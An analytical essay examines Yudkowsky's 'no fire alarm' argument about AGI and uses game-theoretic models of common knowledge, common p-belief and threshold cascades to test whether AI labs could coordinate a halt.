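# The no-fire-alarm argument and common knowledge as a condition for halting AI

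## What the no-fire-alarm argument claims

According to the no-fire-alarm argument, no event before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will make it plain to everyone at once that the time to act has come, so anyone who waits for such an event will wait too long. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, set out the argument in October 2017 in the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit he co-founded, published the essay on its blog.

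Yudkowsky's 2017 essay addressed people who thought it was too early to work on AI safety. He and others now use much the same reasoning to argue for a halt to the training of the most capable AI systems. A halt needs the consent or obedience of many parties. Whether the essay proves that they will never agree in time depends on the steps of its argument.

### What a fire alarm does

Yudkowsky argues that the main function of a fire alarm is to let people leave a building without looking foolish, rather than to provide evidence of a fire, as most people would assume. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence than a bell, and he could not remember ever leaving a building on an alarm and finding a real fire. Yet people who will sit and watch smoke, as students did in a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, will get up for a bell. If doubt about the fire kept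 them in their seats, the bell should keep them there more firmly than the smoke does. Yudkowsky concludes that they are afraid of being the only one to make a fuss, and that they mistake this fear for uncertainty about the fire. The bell removes the fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it too.

Habit is a rival explanation for why people leave when a fire alarm rings. Schools drill children to file out at the bell, and a drilled response looks the same from outside whether or not anyone fears embarrassment. The two explanations are compatible, since drills also teach people what everyone else will do. But the fact that people respond differently to smoke and to a bell isn't enough to distinguish them.

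Yudkowsky's account depends on common knowledge, a concept from philosophy and game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) begins with a weaker condition, mutual knowledge, in which everyone knows a thing but may not know that the others know it. Suppose every student in a class has heard separately that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else has heard. Common knowledge requires that everyone knows the thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

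A puzzle in the same entry illustrates the difference. Two friends at a picnic, Ann and Ben, get sauce on their faces while eating spareribs. Nobody can see their own face, but Ann sees Ben's, Ben sees Ann's and the others see both, so everyone knows that at least one face is dirty. The cook announces this fact, which they all know already, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped. Before he spoke, Ann could not be sure that Ben knew of any dirty face, because if hers were clean he would have seen none. Now she can reason that, if her face were clean, Ben would know that his was dirty and wipe it at the first ring. When he doesn't, she concludes that hers is dirty too and wipes it at the second ring. Ben reasons the same way about her and also wipes his face at the second ring. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm has the same effect as the cook's announcement, because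 it creates common knowledge even when it tells people nothing new about the fire.

Without such a signal, a group can settle into pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately doubt that all is well but mistake each other's outward calm for confidence. The psychologist Dale Miller's review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) gives the example of a lecture that nobody can follow. Each student keeps a hand down for fear of asking something stupid, sees no other hands up, and infers that the others understand. In a 1987 study by Miller and McFarland, confused participants admitted that fear of embarrassment had kept them from asking the experimenter for help, but they assumed that the others had stayed quiet because they understood.

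Yudkowsky suspects that much of the hesitation over AGI is of this kind, and he offers a test for it. Suppose someone thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving within a certain number of years but finds this too uncertain to act on. They then imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same odds and agrees on the right response. The evidence about AGI is unchanged, so if acting now feels quite different to them, uncertainty about the date was not what made them hesitate.

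### Why the signs stay arguable

Yudkowsky accepts that there may be "smoke", meaning evidence of danger that a reasonable person can still explain away. He claims that no clearer evidence will appear until AGI itself is running, and he gives several reasons.

He starts with experts who misjudged their own inventions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was "90%" confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and in 1942 he ran the first one. Both stories are broadly right, but their details are less secure. Wright's remark comes from a speech he gave in Paris in November 1908, which Aviation Quotations reproduces, so it is a rueful recollection from seven years later rather than a forecast recorded at the time.

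Fermi's figure comes from the reminiscences of the physicist Leo Szilard, published in *The Intellectual Migration*. Szilard wanted to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret from Germany. Fermi responded "Nuts!", and when their colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him, he explained that the possibility was remote, about ten per cent. He made this guess early in 1939, just after they learned of the discovery of fission and before they had measured whether fission releases the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn did the experiment and saw the neutrons in an afternoon. Fermi also saw them in his own experiment, and in the following months he worked with Szilard on a possible reactor of uranium and water. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares tell the story more fully in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone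 Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their account, Fermi reconsiders and joins Szilard's efforts at secrecy, but remains sceptical almost until the first reactor runs.

Szilard's account also describes a disagreement over the sober response to the risk, which better evidence would not have settled and which suits the argument better than the failed forecast does. Rabi did not dispute Fermi's ten per cent, but objected that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard adds that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

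Two anecdotes, picked because the forecasts failed, cannot show how often experts fail. Yudkowsky also makes an argument that does not depend on how often they fail. People said flight was fifty years away both when it was and when it was only two years away, because they meant that they could not see how to do it. That can stay true until shortly before someone succeeds. Similarly, someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until a one comes up should expect to need twenty more rolls at every stage, including just before the last roll.

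Progress also depends on the people who know the most, and nearly everyone who judges it knows less than they do. When Fermi's pile ran in a squash court at the University of Chicago, a physicist outside the project could not have learned about it from his own sense of how hard the problem was. That sense also misleads people inside a field, because tools improve. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how far back one had to go before a single computer-science graduate could now do in a week anything that the whole research community could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five years. Researchers at the frontier don't notice the work getting easier, because companies pay them to work on whatever is still hard, so their work will feel hard whether AGI is thirty years away or three.

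The remaining reason is that milestones are hard to interpret. When a computer does something that seemed to require intelligence, AI may be further along than people thought, or the task may be easier than they thought. Yudkowsky argues that the second explanation will usually be a large part of the truth. Nobody knows in advance how much thought a task requires, and the impressive tasks that computers do first will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Some had expected that a computer would need real progress towards AGI to become world chess champion. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, with methods that had few other uses, and observers learned mostly about chess.

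AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional Go player in 2016, looked to Yudkowsky like fairly general techniques applied to one game. He took it as a sign that existing methods would go further than he had thought. But neither he nor anyone else knew whether a win at Go comes ten years before AGI, because there was no earlier case of AGI development to compare with. Others could still answer that Go had turned out to be easy. People can disagree about such results in good faith, because the evidence supports both readings and how much weight each deserves is a matter of judgement.

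The essay's best-known passage describes a conference panel where eminent AI researchers had been agreeing that AGI was very far off. From the audience, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, one panellist named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and another named a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that seems to take common sense to resolve. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Programs were then right 50 to 60 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50, and the panellist was confident that no technique would get them to 80 or 90 per cent in two years. Yudkowsky cared more about the silence. He reasoned that people who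 knew what would be impossible in ten years should have had a list ready of lesser things that were impossible in two. He thought that researchers spoke confidently of distant AGI mostly because it sounded respectable, and as support he cited a survey of researchers in which the wording of the question moved the aggregate forecast by more than seventy years.

By Yudkowsky's reckoning, the Winograd forecast had about a year left to run in October 2017, and it held, though not for long afterwards. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) dates the first score of 72.5 per cent to May 2019 and the first of 90.1 per cent to November of that year. Hector Levesque had proposed the schemas as a replacement for the Turing test, and Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who both worked on the paper, had helped him develop them. Once machines had passed, Kocijan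 and colleagues concluded that solving the schemas is no proxy for common-sense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence". This is a clear case of a milestone that lost its meaning once it was reached. They were not simply moving the goalposts, because the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in an email of February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for the test without solving the problem of understanding.

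Yudkowsky then describes three signs that would convince sceptics that AGI is imminent, drawn from articles, which he does not name, by leading machine learning scientists. The sceptics would have to see personally how to build AGI with the tools they have, stop finding their own jobs difficult, and find an AI clever in ways that still seem magical to them, as opposed to ways that they know how to engineer. He argues that these conditions would be met only when AGI was about to arrive or already had. That is plausible for the first two. He glosses the third as an AI "seeming pretty smart in interaction and conversation", but a system might manage that and still fall well short of AGI, in which case the sign would come early enough to be useful.

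### The argument in premises

Put in order, and with the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. People who see evidence of a danger often fail to act because they fear looking foolish, even when the evidence would justify acting.
2. This fear lifts when it becomes common knowledge that action is due and will not look foolish.
3. An event can create that common knowledge only if its meaning is beyond dispute or if people have agreed on its meaning beforehand.
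4. Every sign of AGI, short of AGI itself, will be open to dispute.
5. People have not agreed beforehand on a sign that will count, and they will not.
6. So no event before AGI will create common knowledge that action is due and acceptable.
7. So people who put off acting until such an event will act too late or not at all.
8. Useful work is possible now, so they should begin now.

Yudkowsky moves almost directly from the claim that the signs of AGI will be disputable to the conclusion that there will be no alarm. But in his own analogy, a real fire alarm is weak and disputable evidence of fire, and it works anyway because people settled long ago what they would do when it rang. A disputable sign of AGI could work in the same way if enough people had committed in advance to acting on it. Yudkowsky does remark that nobody has described such an alarm and argued convincingly for it, and he predicts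 that if someone does, the next person to try will describe a different one. His conclusion requires both that the signs will be disputable and that people won't agree on one in advance, but he gives much less support for the second claim.

### Nearness, danger and permission

Later writers have taken "no fire alarm" to mean at least three things. In the AISafety.info explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, the missing alarm would signal that AGI is near. The explainer notes that AI has passed many proposed thresholds, including chess and Go, without wide agreement that AGI was imminent. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, instead defines a fire alarm as a sign that creates common knowledge that a technology poses an existential risk. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, keeps Yudkowsky's own phrase about action being due and socially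 acceptable, and notes that people use the terms in this area inconsistently. Katja Grace (2021), who disputes the argument, combines danger and acceptability when she paraphrases it as the claim that no development will prove AGI to be a problem clearly enough to make alarm acceptable "instead of embarrassing".

One of these claims can be true without the others. Everyone might agree that AGI is three years away and look forward to it. An AI system far short of AGI might help someone cause a disaster that persuades the world AI is dangerous but gives no evidence of how close AGI is. Respectable people might also begin to speak openly of the danger without any new evidence. Yudkowsky himself mentions three events that made worry about AI more respectable without being technical advances: the publication of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Elon Musk's tweets about it, and the computer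 scientist Stuart Russell's decision to take up the problem in public.

Most of the essay's evidence, including flight, fission, improving tools and devalued milestones, concerns why people cannot tell how far away a technology is. It lends little support to the claim that no event could prove AI dangerous, since nobody can explain away a disaster, as they can a milestone, by saying that the task was easy. The analysis of smoke and fire alarms supports the claim about acceptability, which matters most for Yudkowsky's purpose because he thinks embarrassment holds people back. Gradual change threatens this claim most, because speaking up can become acceptable through many small shifts in who says what, without any single event that people could identify as the alarm.

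### From early research to a halt

In 2017, Yudkowsky was arguing against people who said that work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, could wait until later. Russell had observed that if astronomers saw aliens on course to land in thirty years, nobody would wait for them to get closer before thinking about it, and Yudkowsky wanted the same attitude to alignment. He advised anyone who planned to work on it later to spend a couple of hours every six months on the best scheme they could devise, and to publish it however bad it was. Common knowledge would make this advice more comfortable to follow, but a single researcher who can bear being laughed at can follow it without.

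A halt is different because no one can carry it out alone. Concluding from the essay that a halt will come too late or never requires another premise, that rivals and governments will stop only when it is common knowledge among them that the danger is real and that acting on it is safe. The essay doesn't contain this premise and offers little support for it. The risk for a researcher who starts early is looking silly. A company that stops early could lose to a competitor that carries on, and it would still fear this after a perfectly clear sign of danger if it could not trust the competitor to respond. A government can order a halt within its own borders on the belief of a majority or a few officials, without everyone agreeing or knowing that everyone else agrees.

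Yudkowsky's later work does not rely on the premise either. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another supplement to the 2025 book, he and Soares argue for halting frontier AI development. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that might change what people do. They answer the title's question with "Maybe", which is less definite than Yudkowsky's "Period" in 2017, though the question is somewhat different. They still expect no expert consensus on the meaning of any single observation, partly because developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves. But they can imagine a minor disaster leading to a ban. Their precedent is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government and used the attacks as an opportunity, although it was largely unrelated to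 them. Politicians who were similarly prepared could use an accident with a fairly dumb AI to stop the race to superintelligence. This would require an opportunity and a few prepared people, but not common knowledge.

The 2026 post *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* also starts from MIRI's call for a halt, and it lists the conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. The event must happen early enough to matter, and it must be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, rightly or wrongly, and turn against AI development instead of calling for more of it. A legitimate policy must also be available, with advocates in a position to push it. The list does not include common knowledge. The closest item is suddenness, which is included because it lets a society experience "a moment" together. The post's pessimism about warning shots is chiefly due to the possibility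 that people may blame something other than AI or respond to the harm with more AI. Someone can therefore want a halt and doubt that an alarm will come without believing that a halt depends on common knowledge.

One passage in the 2017 essay suggests that common knowledge would not be enough. Yudkowsky proposes a "law of continued failure", under which institutions that ignore a plain danger today will probably respond badly to a plainer one tomorrow. His example is a country incompetent enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number, which will not become competent when a hundred million of the numbers leak. He and Soares later cited COVID-19 as another example, because the world did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although many experts thought a laboratory leak was possible. If the law holds, the response might be poor even if everyone heard the alarm.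 This pessimism about competence could be right or wrong independently of any claim about who knows what.

### What would count as evidence

Yudkowsky makes firm predictions, but his wording could make them impossible to test in two ways. He speaks of signs that "everyone knows and agrees on", so a single dissenter would be enough to prove him right. He also exempts AGI itself, so a defender could answer any successful alarm by saying that AGI had already arrived. The versions below replace "everyone" with a large majority and assume that the judges fix their definition of AGI before they look at the evidence. They do not mention a halt because the essay makes no prediction about one.

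1. No event before AGI will bring researchers to agree that it is near. The prediction fails if, after some event, four in five of them give AGI better than even odds within ten years and expect their colleagues to do the same.
2. Heads of major AI research groups will go on publicly dismissing fears of human extinction as a distraction from respectable concerns. A year or more before AGI in which none of them did so would refute this.
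3. "AGI within ten years" will remain an embarrassing thing for a researcher to say until very shortly before AGI arrives. Yudkowsky hedges here, but several years in which prominent researchers said it routinely, at no cost to their standing, would count against him.
4. When AI passes a test that experts had named as a sign of AGI, most of them will decide that the test was easier than it looked. Chess and the Winograd schemas fit. A test that led most of its former sceptics to announce that AGI was close would not.
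5. No proposed alarm will win general acceptance. If the leading AI companies or governments adopted one definition and bound themselves in advance to act on it, this would be false.
6. Any general panic will be unrelated to real progress, set off by something like a Hollywood film and concerned with relatively trivial dangers. Widespread public alarm that followed an actual advance in AI, and that centred on losing control of it, would be evidence against this.
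7. People who put off safety work until AI is better understood will put it off again after the next year's advances. The test is whether many of them start after a particular event and give that event as their reason.
8. Until the end, people who want to act on the approach of AGI will be afraid of looking stupid or frightened. Private surveys of researchers and officials could show that the fear had gone, and they would have to ask separately whether people had stopped being afraid or had only come to think the danger worth the embarrassment.

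## Game theory: when stopping together requires common knowledge

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to check whether a halt depends on common knowledge. In some situations, rivals need to be nearly sure that the others will stop before they stop themselves. In others, moderate confidence is enough, and in still others, certainty makes no difference.

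### From conventions to public rituals

The idea of common knowledge is older than the term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they know what to expect of one another. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go where the other will look, which depends on where the other expects them to go, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work in his 1969 book *Convention*, which introduced the term "common knowledge". He used the idea to explain conventions such as the meanings of words, which each person follows because they expect everyone else to.

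Nobody can think an infinite series of thoughts, so Lewis looked for something finite that would generate one. In the example of the late instructor, suppose one student tells the whole class that the instructor will be late. Everyone present then has reason to believe that the instructor will be late, that the announcement took place, and that everyone else has reason to believe it took place. If the students also know that they all reason alike, every further level of reasons to believe follows, whether or not anyone works it out. People can share a false belief in this way, as they do when a false alarm empties a building, and Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" "unfortunate" because the shared beliefs may be false.

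The mathematician Robert Aumann published the best-known formal version in 1976. In this approach, an event is a set of possible states of the world. Take two AI labs, and let E be the set of states in which a certain danger is real. K₁(E) is the set of states in which Lab 1 knows that the danger is real, and K₂(E) is the set in which Lab 2 knows it. The symbol ∩ picks out the states that two sets share. Then:

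- K(E) = K₁(E) ∩ K₂(E)
- K²(E) = K(K(E)), K³(E) = K(K²(E)), and so on
- C(E) = K(E) ∩ K²(E) ∩ K³(E) ∩ …

K(E) is the set of states in which both labs know of the danger, which is mutual knowledge. In K²(E), both labs also know that both know of it. C(E), common knowledge, is the set of states in which every statement in the series is true. Aumann's definition avoids the series. As the economist Stephen Morris restates it in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (1999), E is common knowledge when something has happened that implies E and that could not happen without both labs knowing it had happened. The cook's announcement at the picnic was such an event.

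In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe applied common knowledge, a concept from logic and economics, to ceremonies, rallies and other public gatherings. The article *From weddings to football, the value of communal activities* explains his thesis with the example of a presidential inauguration, where the president's words matter less than the viewers' knowledge that everyone else is watching too. Chwe argues that this knowledge matters because people are more willing to support an authority, or a movement against one, when they expect others to support it.

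The psychologist Steven Pinker brought the subject to a wide readership in 2025 with his book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*. In *From Game Theory to Gossip*, his summary of the book, he argues that people recognize that something is public without reasoning through each step of "I know that she knows", which most of them cannot follow past three or four steps. He retells a Soviet joke about a man who hands out blank leaflets at a Moscow station because what he would have written is so obvious. Pinker also describes how people avoid common knowledge on purpose. A veiled bribe lets both sides understand the offer without either having to acknowledge that the other understood it. Rival companies could likewise all be aware of a danger and be glad that nobody has said so in a way that requires a response.

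Pinker writes that common knowledge is necessary for coordination, and that nothing less can guarantee that a separated couple will find each other. But people often act together without a guarantee when they think it will probably work. Whether two labs would do so depends on what they stand to gain or lose.

### Two labs and a pause

Suppose the danger is real and two labs must each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to pause. If both pause, each gains 10. A lab that pauses alone loses 15, because it falls behind and the danger remains. A lab that carries on gets 0 whatever the other does. Each cell of the table lists Lab 1's payoff first.

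| | Lab 2 pauses | Lab 2 carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 pauses | 10, 10 | −15, 0 |
| Lab 1 carries on | 0, −15 | 0, 0 |

We can use these made-up numbers to calculate how much trust a pause requires. If Lab 1 assigns probability p to Lab 2 pausing, its own expected payoff from pausing is 10p − 15(1 − p), which is at least 0 when p is at least 0.6. In general, the threshold is the loss from pausing alone divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from pausing together, here 15/25.

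The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither lab could do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both labs pause, and in the other, both carry on. Both labs prefer to pause together, but they may still carry on even if they both know this.

### The electronic mail game

The strongest argument for the importance of common knowledge comes from the economist Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), in which two parties cannot act no matter how many assurances they exchange. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) retells it as a story about two generals who must attack together, which fits the case of the two labs.

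Both labs initially think there is a one in five chance that the danger is not real. Only Lab 1 finds out whether it is. If the danger is real, the labs' computers automatically exchange messages. Lab 1's computer sends a warning, Lab 2's computer confirms receipt, Lab 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a one in a hundred chance of being lost.

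The proof depends on what happens in that safe state, and it needs three assumptions.

- When there is no danger, pausing is a mistake whatever the other lab does. Say that it costs 15 even if both pause.
- Lab 2 learns of the danger only from the warning, and Lab 1 sends no warning when there is no danger.
- The safe state is likely enough that a lab which hears nothing would rather carry on. With these payoffs, the lab must put more than 0.4 on being safe.

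The third assumption is easy to satisfy because, with messages this reliable, an initial chance of about 0.7 per cent that there is no danger would be enough. But if both labs were certain from the start that the danger was real, the argument could not begin.

In the first case, Lab 2 has received no warning. Either there is no danger, which had a probability of 0.2, or there is danger and the warning was lost, which had a probability of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Lab 2 is therefore about 96 per cent sure that there is no danger, and it carries on.

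Now suppose Lab 1 knows the danger is real and has sent its warning, but has received no confirmation. Either the warning was lost, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost. The first is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can be lost only if the warning arrived. The odds are 0.01 to 0.0099, so Lab 1 assigns a probability of about 50.25 per cent to Lab 2 having heard nothing, in which case Lab 2 will carry on. The probability that Lab 2 will pause is therefore below 50 per cent, and Lab 1 needs it to be 60 per cent before pausing itself, so Lab 1 carries on even though it knows the danger is real.

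Next, suppose Lab 2 has received the warning and confirmed it, but has heard nothing since. Its confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than Lab 1's reply is. If the confirmation was lost, Lab 1 is in the position just described and will carry on, so Lab 2 carries on too. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations. Even after fifty, neither lab pauses, although each knows that the danger is real, knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels.

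*Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) shows that the result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and that it can also hold among more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. A round of two-way meetings between labs might therefore achieve less than a single meeting that all of them attend.

Uncertainty about timing can also prevent a pause, even when every message arrives. In an example that Morris and Shin adapt from Halpern and Moses, a message takes either no time or a short fixed time, and the parties have no common clock. Suppose the delay is either zero or one day, and the payoffs above accrue daily. Lab 1 would expect to lose 2.5 by pausing on a day when there is only an even chance that Lab 2 has paused, so it waits another day to be sure. Lab 2 also waits until it is sure that Lab 1 has already paused, so neither ever pauses. An agreed calendar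 date would solve this if each lab trusted the other to keep it.

The same problem can arise without messages. Morris and Shin point to work by Carlsson and van Damme in which it arises because each player has a slightly inaccurate private reading of the situation. This is closer to the position of labs that run their own tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose two labs each plan to pause if their own reading is above some cut-off. A lab whose reading is right at the cut-off thinks the other lab's reading is about as likely to be below it as above. It therefore sees about a one-half chance that the other will pause, which is too low to justify pausing itself. Raising the cut-off doesn't help, because a lab whose reading is at the new cut-off faces the same uncertainty.

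But the unravelling can stop if a higher reading also makes a joint pause worth more. Once that value exceeds 15, the threshold falls below one half and a lab at the cut-off is willing to pause. Evidence of a graver danger could therefore produce a pause without becoming common knowledge, because it raises what the labs would gain by pausing together.

### Why less than certainty is enough

People coordinate all the time, even though Rubinstein's game makes coordination look almost impossible. In *contra common knowledge*, Abram Demski argues that true common knowledge never occurs, because it requires everyone to be absolutely certain that it has occurred, so coordination can't depend on it. People still manage to meet for dinner using messaging services that show a tick when the other person has read a message. Demski concludes that a theory is mistaken if it implies that such ticks make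 the dinner impossible.

He also points out a weakness in the proof. Each step shows only that a lab wants to carry on in slightly more cases than its rival does. The steps lead to never pausing only if each lab is sure that the other will follow the whole chain of reasoning. A reader of the essay suggests another way to avoid the conclusion, in which people treat "five or more confirmations" as a single category and act on it. This plausibly describes what people do, but as Demski admits, it doesn't yet explain when they would do it.

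Morris and Shin call the endless confirmations foolish and show that a single message with no confirmation does better, even when the players are perfectly rational. Lab 1 sends its warning and pauses. Because it expects no reply, it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the warning having arrived, and its expected payoff from pausing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 15 = 9.75. Lab 2 pauses if it gets the warning, because it knows that Lab 1 is pausing. Each lab's choice is the best response to the other's, and when the danger is real the labs pause together 99 per cent of the time.

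The two systems differ in whether they create common p-belief, a concept Dov Monderer and Dov Samet developed in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989). It replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p". For an event to be common p-belief, each person must put its chance at p or higher, must also put at p or higher the chance that all of them do this, and so on without end. The single warning, once it arrives, makes the danger common 0.99-belief. The endless confirmations never make it common p-belief for any p of one half or more, even when they produce fifty levels of knowledge, because there is always a last message whose sender thinks it probably got lost.

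Whether a plan to pause together will hold depends on common p-belief, so its definition needs to be exact. Morris compares it with a chain in which Lab 1 believes that Lab 2 believes that Lab 1 believes, and so on. The two are the same when the labs are fully certain, but otherwise the chain can hold nearly always while common p-belief never holds, because a lab that assigns probability 0.6 to each of two statements may assign a much lower probability to both being true.

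A public event can give each of two labs enough confidence that the other will pause. Suppose an AI system causes an accident that could happen only if the danger is real, and each lab has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the news. A lab that sees it gives a probability of 0.95 that the other has seen it too. If each lab pauses on seeing the news, each is right to do so, because 0.95 is well above the required 0.6. A fire bell is almost certain to reach everyone in a building, but news of the accident doesn't have to be that certain to reach every lab.

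The accident need not be conclusive evidence either. Suppose it makes the danger only 90 per cent likely, and a lab that pauses loses 15 if the danger turns out not to be real. The chance that the danger is real and that the other lab saw the news is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. To reach 0.6, a lab must see about a 0.70 chance that the other lab, if it saw the news, will take it as the cue to pause. Yudkowsky's claim that people will be able to argue about every sign matters most for this last figure, because a lab can find the evidence convincing and still expect its rival to explain it away.

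Coordinating a pause gets harder as the number of labs grows. If a pause works only when every lab joins, and each lab independently has a 95 per cent chance of noticing the event and responding, then a lab facing nine others can be about 63 per cent sure that all of them will join. With ten others, the figure falls just below 60 per cent. In practice, news usually reaches all the labs or none, which makes coordination much easier than if each lab's chance of noticing were independent, but doubts about how each lab will respond still add up.

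Even if the danger were fully common knowledge, "nobody pauses" would still be an equilibrium, because a lab that expects the other to carry on expects to lose 15 by pausing. Each lab also needs to expect the other to pause, and an AI accident, unlike a fire bell, does not create that expectation by itself.

Labs need less shared belief if they lose less by pausing alone. If a lone pause meant a loss of 5 instead of 15, the threshold would be one third. In the electronic mail game, a Lab 1 that has received no confirmation still puts the probability that its warning arrived at nearly one half, so it would pause and the unravelling would not begin. Morris and Shin report a general result, due to Kajii and Morris, for thresholds below one half. If the parties start from the same probabilities and the danger is very likely from the outset, the danger will probably be common belief at the level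 they need, however badly they communicate. For a threshold of one third and a danger that is 95 per cent likely, the chance of this is at least 90 per cent. Insuring a lab against the losses from stopping first could therefore partly replace an alarm.

A halt may also be easier to coordinate than a finely graded slowdown because it is a yes-or-no choice. Morris and Shin show that when people choose from a continuous range, common p-belief can fail to let them coordinate their response to the evidence. In their example, two generals at peace want to meet at the same spot on a long street, at one end in dry weather and at the other in wet. One of them relies on a forecast with a small chance of error. Each moves his choice slightly towards the other end in case the forecast is wrong, then has to allow for the other doing the same, until they go to the same spot in all weathers. The result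 is so stark because each general's own position matters to him only for matching the other's. Two labs that tried to match their speed of development to the evidence could face the same difficulty, though labs with a direct interest in choosing the right speed would still respond somewhat to the evidence.

### Thresholds and hidden opinions

In both games the players choose without seeing each other's choice. In many collective actions, though, people can see what others are doing and join once enough others have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. In his example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, one after seeing one other person riot, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks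 a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting.

Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is one with someone whose threshold is two. The first person breaks the window, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with a single rioter. He imagines newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds differ by only one person. He therefore warns that it is risky to infer people's attitudes from what a group does. If almost no one in a profession speaks publicly about a danger, the reason may be that few are worried, or that a gap among the lowest thresholds keeps others from joining the first to speak.

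A cascade of this kind does not need common knowledge. The fiftieth person to join only has to see that 49 others have joined, and doesn't need an opinion about what they believe about each other. The cascade doesn't need an alarm either, since one person's decision can set it off on an ordinary day. But someone has to start it. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) contrast Granovetter's first crowd with one that is much more eager to act but does nothing, because everyone is waiting for somebody else to throw the first rock. The two labs are in the same position, because each will pause only if the other does, and leading labs have said that none of them will slow down alone. A third lab that was willing to pause by itself could change the outcome if the other two saw it stop and each needed only one other lab to pause.

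Such cascades are probably less fragile than the hundred-person example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko find that a little randomness in individuals' choices makes the group's behaviour less sensitive to its exact composition, because someone who acts on impulse before their threshold is met can fill a gap in the thresholds. This works better in a crowd than among a handful of companies, where few people could act on impulse and each decision passes through a board.

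Thresholds are also hard to observe, because people hide them. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's views in public because of social pressure. He developed the idea in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* and used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody. Many citizens disliked their governments but said otherwise, so nobody could tell how few open protesters were needed for the rest to join. As more people spoke out, it became safer for others to do the same, and they did.

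Preference falsification feeds pluralistic ignorance, because when people conceal their doubts, others mistake their apparent calm for real calm. Kuran's account gives those who want a halt some reason for hope, since opinion could shift quickly without new evidence. But some people who join a growing movement may be hiding doubts about it, which is a reason for caution.

Tom Slee's critical essay *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) describes cascade models as one of the strongest currents in the debate over the Arab Spring. Such explanations are easier to give after an event than before it. Since nobody can inspect hidden thresholds in advance, almost any uprising, or the absence of one, will fit some distribution of them. The models show that a sudden change in what people say is possible, but not that one is near.

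### Three situations in which labs might halt

The two-lab example is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the other to. Shared belief matters most in this kind of game. The premise that halting requires common knowledge is still too strong if it means common knowledge in the exact sense, because each lab needs only 0.6 confidence that the other will pause. The premise is true in a weaker form, since neither lab will pause without substantial confidence that the other is about to. The volunteer's dilemma has no such requirement, because a single helper is enough.

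The labs could also create that confidence without an alarm. Lab 1 could announce that it will pause on a certain date. As Demski points out for two generals, the announcement is believable because the sender has no reason to lie. Carrying on is worth 0 to Lab 1 whether or not Lab 2 stops, so Lab 1 gains nothing by tricking Lab 2 into stopping. A pledge to pause only if the other lab does could remove the risk of stopping alone.

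The position changes if a lab gains from carrying on while its rival pauses. Suppose this is worth 18, because the lab takes the rival's customers and gets ahead. Each lab then does better by carrying on whatever its rival does, getting 18 instead of 10 if the rival pauses and 0 instead of −15 if it does not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a lab does better by carrying on even if it is certain that its rival will pause. A lab's announcement that it will pause is no longer believable, because the lab wants its rival to pause whether or not it plans to do so itself.

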